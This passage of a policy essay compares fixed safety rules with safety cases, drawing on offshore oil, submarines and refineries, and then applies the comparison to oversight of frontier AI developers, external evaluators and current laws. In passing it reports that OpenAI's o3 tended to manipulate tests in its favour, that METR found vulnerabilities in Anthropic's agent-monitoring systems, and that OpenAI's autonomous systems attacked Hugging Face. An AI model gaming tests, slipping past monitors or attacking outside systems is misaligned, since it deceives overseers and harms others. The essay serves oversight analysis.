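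Fixed rules can store what people learned from past accidents. Leveson's main example is SUBSAFE, which the US Navy created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. According to Navy testimony published by SpaceRef, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, one every three years on average. By 2003 it had lost only one more, the *Scorpion* in 1968, and that submarine was not certified under SUBSAFE. (Leveson's testimony said that the Navy had lost none, but that is true only of certified submarines, as NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, puts it.)

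At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so the improvement can't be luck. It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to SUBSAFE, because the old rate includes losses going back to 1915, when submarines were primitive.

The Navy changed its safety criteria 37 times in the programme's first 11 years and then collected them in a manual in 1974. Submarine builders now benefit from those changes without rediscovering the reasons for them. A safety case can also record lessons, but British safety cases are confidential, so a lesson may stay with the company that learned it.

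### Where fixed rules fail

The Navy could change its criteria so often because one organisation owned the submarines and set their safety requirements. British officials had been slow to write offshore rules before Piper Alpha. Wilkinson argues that rule-writers could never have kept up with offshore technology, and that trying to do so would have stifled innovation, including new safety measures.

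He also lists what those rules would have had to cover: floating drilling rigs, platforms tethered to the seabed, steel platforms that stand on it, and ships that process and store oil. Even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. This is the same argument as Coglianese and Lazer's about companies that are alike, and it answers Leveson's submarine example well. But the argument is weaker for single components. Despite their differences, nearly all the platforms had risers, and one rule about riser valves suited almost every one.

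A prescriptive rule also lets a company stop thinking about safety beyond what the rule requires, which is the compliance mentality that Cullen saw in the North Sea before 1988. Uber broke no rule when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, and Boeing had no duty to reassess an angle sensor it hadn't changed. Coglianese and Lazer describe a milder version in pollution control, where a factory required to install a particular filter may rely on it and never look for a process that uses less of the polluting chemical.

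### What each approach costs

The offshore industry had to comply with both kinds of rule within a few years, so their costs can be compared directly. Aberdeen University researchers estimated that complying with the safety case regulations cost the industry between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion by the end of 1995. HSE put the cost of the 1989 valve rule at about £800 million, or roughly £4 million for each of the 192 valves the government counted. The valve rule covered only one component, but it cost well over half as much as the duty to examine every major hazard on every installation.

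Nineteen companies gave the researchers a breakdown of the £971 million they had spent or committed because of the safety case regulations between 1992 and 1995:

| Purpose | £ million |
|---|---|
| Writing and revising safety cases | 134.5 |
| Refuges where people can shelter from a fire | 201.7 |
| Moving or separating the living quarters | 120.5 |
| Shutdown valves, including valves on the seabed | 77.5 |
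| Gas detection | 69.7 |
| Other equipment and physical work | 310.2 |
| Management systems, safety staff, training and other costs | 57.0 |

About 80% of the money went on physical changes and only 14% on documents. The documents cost somewhat more than this, because most companies left out senior managers' time, which the researchers thought could add about £100 million across the industry. Even so, if HSE had ordered the same refuges, walls and valves directly, the companies would still have spent most of the money.

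However, HSE would have had to know which measures each platform needed. A uniform order can waste money at sites that don't need the equipment, whereas a safety case lets the operator argue that a measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

The 19 companies spent £4.9 million, or half of one percent of the total, on improving permit systems like the one that broke down on Piper Alpha. A better procedure costs far less than a steel wall, so spending is a poor measure of how much a change matters, and the small share doesn't mean the companies neglected the problem. Most managers told the researchers that new attitudes and procedures had done more for safety than new equipment.

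The same companies reported less than £20 million in financial benefits from 1988 to 1995, although all of them insisted there were others they couldn't measure. If the reported figures are right, safety work didn't pay for itself in the short run, and requiring companies to plan would probably have achieved much less if regulators had no power to refuse their plans.

Safety cases have probably become more expensive to produce since 1995. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) describes cases of 800 to 1,000 pages, with well over 100 on the safety management system alone. The number of regulations governing safety cases rose from 17 to 41 between 1992 and 2015. A British safety case has to be self-contained, so each specialist who assesses it wants enough detail on their own subject. Thompson and Taylor question whether it should also have to cover things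 like room temperatures and washbasins.

They are consultants themselves, yet they ask whether safety cases mainly keep consultants "busy in well-paid jobs". Their complaint suggests that a regime meant to replace detailed rules about platforms can produce detailed rules about documents. They would keep the system, but suggest adding a short version for the crew and replacing copied detail with links to the company's databases.

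These figures don't show which approach saved more lives for the money. To work that out, researchers would need to know how many deaths the valves and the safety cases each prevented, and they can't separate the two effects using the accident records. Car equipment is one of the few cases with a usable estimate.

### Combining the two

Cullen recommended both kinds of rule, and Britain adopted both. The simplest way to combine them is to set a fixed minimum and make the company justify its decisions beyond that. On a North Sea riser, the first shutdown valve is compulsory, so reviewers can spend their time on whether the operator should add a second one on the seabed.

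In 1995 oil companies' most common fear about the new regime was a return to prescription, mainly because of new regulations on fires, explosions and emergencies that were meant to support the safety case. One manager said that such regulations threatened to weaken the safety case. A company could well treat a minimum as all it has to do. British law discourages this because the duty to reduce risk continues after a company meets the minimum, but inspectors have to enforce that duty or the minimum will become the standard.

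A regulator can also make the fixed rule the default and let a company depart from it by showing that another method is just as safe. Aviation's software standard works roughly like this. Companies then write arguments only for their departures from the rule, so reviewers have far fewer to read. The weakness is that the company chooses when to depart, and Leveson had heard from firms that wanted safety cases in order to escape existing procedures.

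Regulators can prescribe the analysis as well as the equipment. In older branches of engineering, codes often specify which calculations an engineer must do for a particular structure, so a reviewer knows what to expect and notices what is missing. Regulators could likewise specify the evidence required for familiar types of systems, and leave companies to construct their own arguments only for unfamiliar ones.

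Over time, regulators can also turn good arguments into rules. HSE's questions led the owner of one drilling rig to promise heat protection along the route to the lifeboats. If different companies keep giving reviewers the same answer, regulators can require that measure and stop asking about it.

### The refinery at Richmond

American officials argued over these choices after an accident at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe burst and released a cloud of flammable vapour, which caught fire. Nineteen workers in the cloud escaped without serious injury, but about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment over the following weeks.

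Sulphur in the crude oil had thinned the pipe. KQED's *US Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014) reports that the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, blamed Chevron for repeatedly failing to follow its own experts' advice to install a safer type of steel. California already required refineries to analyse their hazards. But it didn't require a formal review of the ways equipment can deteriorate, and the team analysing this part of the refinery didn't identify the type of corrosion that caused the fire, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2018).

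In December 2013 the CSB's staff proposed that California adopt safety cases for refineries. Don Holmstrom, who led the investigation, said in the CSB's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* that existing rules lacked an "adaptable, rigorously inspected, goal-setting approach". A month later the board voted two to one against adopting the staff's report.

*Richmond* (Rogers, 2014) reported the arguments over adopting safety cases. Board members Beth Rosenberg and Mark Griffon voted against adoption. Rosenberg called safety cases a long-term plan and wanted "more immediate remedies". Griffon wanted more study and more proposals for strengthening the powers that state and county regulators already had. The oil industry warned of complexity without guaranteed benefits. Some labour representatives feared that safety cases would draw effort away from practical changes such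 as higher fines and a faster appeals process. The board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, replied that the current system was "clearly not working".

Rosenberg had a good point about this fire. The fix was known, so an order to replace vulnerable pipes would have been the quickest remedy. Chevron's hazard analysis left out the corrosion, so a safety case based on it would have too. A reviewer who knew refineries might still have asked about corrosion, and could then have made Chevron explain why it had rejected its experts' advice. But the reviewer would have had to learn about that advice first, and regulators don't always hear about such internal concerns. The engineers' doubts at Boeing, for example, never reached the FAA.

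The board unanimously approved a revised report in November 2014. CSB (2014) presented it as a call to strengthen California's existing rules, while Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* (2014) described it as a renewed call for safety cases. Both descriptions are fair, because the recommendation kept most of what the staff wanted, including a review by competent officials, but didn't require refineries to get those officials' acceptance to operate.

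California's new rule took effect on 1 October 2017. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* compares it with the recommendation:

| What the CSB asked for | What California adopted |
|---|---|
| A written analysis of hazards and safeguards | Required |
| A review of how pipes and equipment deteriorate | Required |
| A preference for removing a hazard over adding protection against it | Required, through a formal analysis of the options |
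| Review of the hazard analysis by competent officials | Not required, but officials can ask to see it |
| Preventive inspections by the regulator | Not required, but officials may carry them out, and companies must audit themselves every three years |

California therefore strengthened the duty to plan and prescribed the review that would have addressed this corrosion. It did not require an automatic outside examination, which would have made the rule a justification requirement. The CSB accepted the result as an adequate alternative in July 2021. Refineries must now also publish safety indicators each year, and the CSB closed its recommendation on these indicators in March 2026 (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*).

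The CSB based these decisions on what California had required, not on whether refineries had fewer fires or leaks. Researchers could test for an effect by comparing Californian refineries, before and after October 2017, with those in states that kept the older federal rule, such as Texas. Consistent figures for the earlier years may be hard to find. *Regulatory approaches*, a study prompted by the Richmond fire, reported in 2017 that companies had only recently begun to collect uniform data.

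It also noted that in several accidents around the world, companies had correctly identified the hazards but then failed in their operations. This suggests that California could use a simpler measure, such as how long a refinery takes to replace a pipe after its own engineers recommend replacing it.

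## Justification requirements for developers of advanced AI

Companies that build the most capable AI models release new ones every few months, and engineers have not agreed on a set of measures that would make them safe. Regulators therefore have few fixes to order, which makes a duty to justify more attractive. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers write a safety case before major decisions such as releasing a model. An independent reviewer would examine it, and the company's board or a regulator would then use it to decide whether to go ahead. ("Frontier AI" means general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can do.)

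### The 2024 proposal

Some developers already had safety frameworks, company-wide policies that list dangerous abilities and promise extra safeguards for any model that has them. Suppose a framework requires no extra safeguards for a model that scores below 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a new model scores 40. In a safety case, the developer must report that score and also explain why 50 is the right limit and why the test would have revealed the danger. Until the developer gives a convincing argument, the reviewer assumes that the model is unsafe.

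Buhl and colleagues list six conditions under which safety cases suit an industry better than specific rules:

| Condition | Why it matters for AI |
|---|---|
| Experts can't say which precise measures are enough | The systems are new, poorly understood and used for almost anything |
| Rules are slow to change | An outdated rule would lock in poor safety practices |
| Developers know more than regulators | Expertise is concentrated in the companies, which also see new models first |
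| The activity is very risky | Experts disagree about the danger but can't rule it out |
| Few developers are covered | A handful of companies build these models, though this may change |
| Developers can afford the cost | Only well-funded companies can build the models at all |

The last two rows show that a duty to justify would be affordable, but they don't show that it would work. The third row is only partly convincing, because a developer has far more information about its model than any official does but may still not know what would make the model safe. The comparison also leaves out whether the regulator can judge a developer's justification. Buhl and colleagues treat this as favoring neither approach, since officials need expertise both to write rules and to review arguments.

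They still see a role for rules. Regulators could prescribe safeguards for well-understood risks and turn the best arguments about today's most advanced models into rules for later models of similar ability. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence that safety cases work in any industry.

### Objections to the proposal

The most basic difficulty is the lack of an agreed method for showing that a very capable model is safe. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that a model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. That argument fails once models are capable enough to cause one, and there were no established methods for making alternative arguments, such as that safeguards will hold. They warned that if developers and regulators don't solve these problems, the conclusions of safety cases could be unreliable and people could trust them too much.

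They answer that a developer who can't produce an adequate safety case for a dangerous model shouldn't release it. That position is consistent, but it requires a regulator willing to stop a company for lacking a safety case that none of its competitors can produce either. HSE faced similar pressure as its offshore deadline approached, and an AI regulator might respond by accepting weak arguments.

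Safety engineers have since tried to improve the methods. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral training centre for safe AI, reworks earlier sketches of AI safety cases using techniques from older safety-critical industries. By then, leading developers had written safety cases into their policies, and international research agendas included them. Better methods would make arguments easier to check, but they wouldn't supply standards to check them against. HSE's engineers could tell Areva what was wrong with the EPR because the nuclear industry already had standards for independent safety systems.

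Commercial pressure also limits the time available to look for faults. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that in April 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, complained of having had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3. METR still found that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and suggested that more effort might reveal more. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

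Even without such pressure, models change quickly. The dated list of METR's assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes four OpenAI releases between 27 February and 19 November 2025, an average of 88 days apart. If a regulator took two months to review each safety case, the review would take up most of the time between releases. An offshore safety case, by contrast, described equipment that might stay in place for decades. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case could include a margin for improvement, such as covering any version trained with up to 10% more computing power. The developer would need a new case only when a model exceeded the margin. This would save work on small updates but not on new generations of models.

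Few people are qualified to review developers' safety reasoning. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the state of the science of AI evaluation and the independence of the organisations that practise it. Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, wrote that it wants its evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models go wrong and to have no financial stake in the company. These requirements conflict in a young field, because AI companies employ many of the people who understand how the tests go wrong.

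### What the law requires

As of December 2026, developers of advanced AI have several legal duties that resemble a justification requirement. The laws differ in whether a company must publish a general policy, give reasons for releasing a particular model, or satisfy someone who can refuse approval.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a full justification requirement. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms on a very large scale. A code of practice from July 2025 offers them a recognised way to comply. A company that signs the code must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, justifying in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must also describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is a good way to make the writers consider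 how they might be wrong. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, and the company doesn't have to wait for approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, require the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's 1984 rules for chemical sites worked similarly.

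California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and what part outside evaluators played. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They don't have to show that the risk is acceptable, and no official decides whether it is.

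California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. These duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine would cost less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to make vague commitments that are hard to break.

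New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely, but it gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident and creates an office to oversee them. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court might have had to judge a company's reasons, at least after the fact. The governor and legislators removed that ban from the final law.

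The federal government has relied on promises from AI developers. At the White House on 29 September 2026, AI executives agreed to an accord on safety standards. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January 2027. These pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

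| Rule | Company publishes a policy | Company gives reasons for a particular model | Someone can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with code of practice | A summary, if needed | Yes, in a justification sent to the AI Office | Not before release, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only a summary of its risk assessment | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Much as in California | No |
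| White House accord | A roadmap for safety controls | No | No |
| British offshore safety cases, for comparison | No | Yes, for each installation | HSE, before the installation may operate |

### What review of Anthropic's risk reports changed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published risk reports and let METR criticise them publicly. The reviews show in unusual detail how a company argues that its models are safe and what an outside reviewer adds.

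In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The main concern was research on AI itself, since a model that could do such research unaided might speed up AI development dangerously. Most of Anthropic's tests were no longer informative because they had become too easy for its models, so Anthropic based its argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

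METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in that survey. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. By comparison, Buhl and colleagues illustrate a safety target with a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The two figures measure different things, since a model could replace a researcher without causing a disaster, but a survey this coarse can't support a claim that the risk is very low.

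The wording also favored the reassuring answer. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five employees still gave less reassuring answers at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

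METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured these employees, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, questioning only the people who gave worrying answers makes the final result more reassuring. This is the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about in safety cases. The prospect of outside review hadn't prevented it, but the review did catch it. METR read the evidence closely enough to find one miscounted answer, whereas the Nimrod's independent adviser approved work without reading the reports.

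METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Given only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. A regulator would therefore have had good grounds to reject Anthropic's argument, even though the conclusion seems to have been right. A regulator reviewing the report before release also could not have used the evidence from public use.

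The most direct result of the review was a correction. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one employee had not answered the question. It also recommended larger surveys with more neutral wording and more finely graded answer choices, which could improve the next report. The review couldn't have delayed the release, because the public was already using the model. METR began its official review on 6 March and published the results nine weeks later, on 8 May (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

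METR had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's next report, from August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. But METR thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it did not publish its review until 5 November, 16 weeks later.

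METR could also compare the public report with a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public report had no way to know how close the figure was to double, and an outsider with access to both versions could tell them.

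Outside assessors can't always disclose the evidence behind their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what it had to leave out. But unlike the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which can refuse a safety case, METR could only publish any disagreement.

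### When safety work changed a safeguard

At least one safety assessment has led a developer to strengthen its safeguards. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. It released the model that May with stricter protections than its earlier models had. The company's own policy required these protections even though it was unsure whether the model was dangerous. Supporters of safety cases expect them to work this way, with the developer bearing the burden of proof. But no law required the policy, and the company could change it.

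An outside test led to the other change. METR examined the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR judged that none of them seriously undermined the main claims in an earlier risk report on Opus 4.6. METR attacked the safeguards themselves instead of only assessing the argument for them, so the result is better evidence for testing than for written justification. A regulator could order such a test without requiring a safety case, although a safety case would help it decide which safeguards to test.

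Neither case shows that having to write a report for outsiders prompted the change. Anthropic invited the review, and companies that do so may already be more willing to fix problems.

### Assessors inside the companies

In summer 2026, details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside evaluators had often tested only a model's finished version, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that some of the worst risks may come from models companies use internally, and that those risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model.

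Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it benefits when companies give more evaluators access. But its point about timing matters for the law, because a report due when a model goes on the market comes too late to prevent an accident during training or internal use. California addresses this gap by requiring summaries of risks from internal use, but these only inform officials.

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to concerns about these risks by promising to let outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms vary:

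| Assessor and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | In its autumn assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected documents | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

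In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything more. Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

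Critics think the limits are too tight. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz adds that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

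OpenAI replied to NPR that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a process to get the company to confirm what they learn informally. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and deserves some credit for starting voluntarily.

The restrictions on messages and conversations could matter a lot. The Boeing engineer's question about a single sensor was in an email, so an assessor who could read only finished safety analyses and test results would probably have missed it. A company has legitimate reasons to protect private conversations and trade secrets, but it could let assessors search messages about safety without letting them publish what they find.

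Another difficulty is how to pay evaluators without compromising their independence. METR and Transluce accept no fee for their assessments, although companies may provide computing power. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This investment could ease the shortage of reviewers, but an evaluator whose business depends on AI companies has a reason not to upset them. A levy on all developers, with a public body choosing the evaluators, would weaken that incentive.

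None of these assessors can stop a release. The companies also choose the assessors and agree with them in advance on what they will examine, so staff know which questions to expect. The agreements do not yet show whether scrutiny makes models safer. Transluce was due to start its six weeks in early December 2026, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027.

European officials are better placed to find out, because they receive companies' reasons for particular models and can act on them. If the AI Office published figures on the results of its questions, as HSE did in 1995, people could see whether they were changing models and safeguards or mostly producing longer reports.
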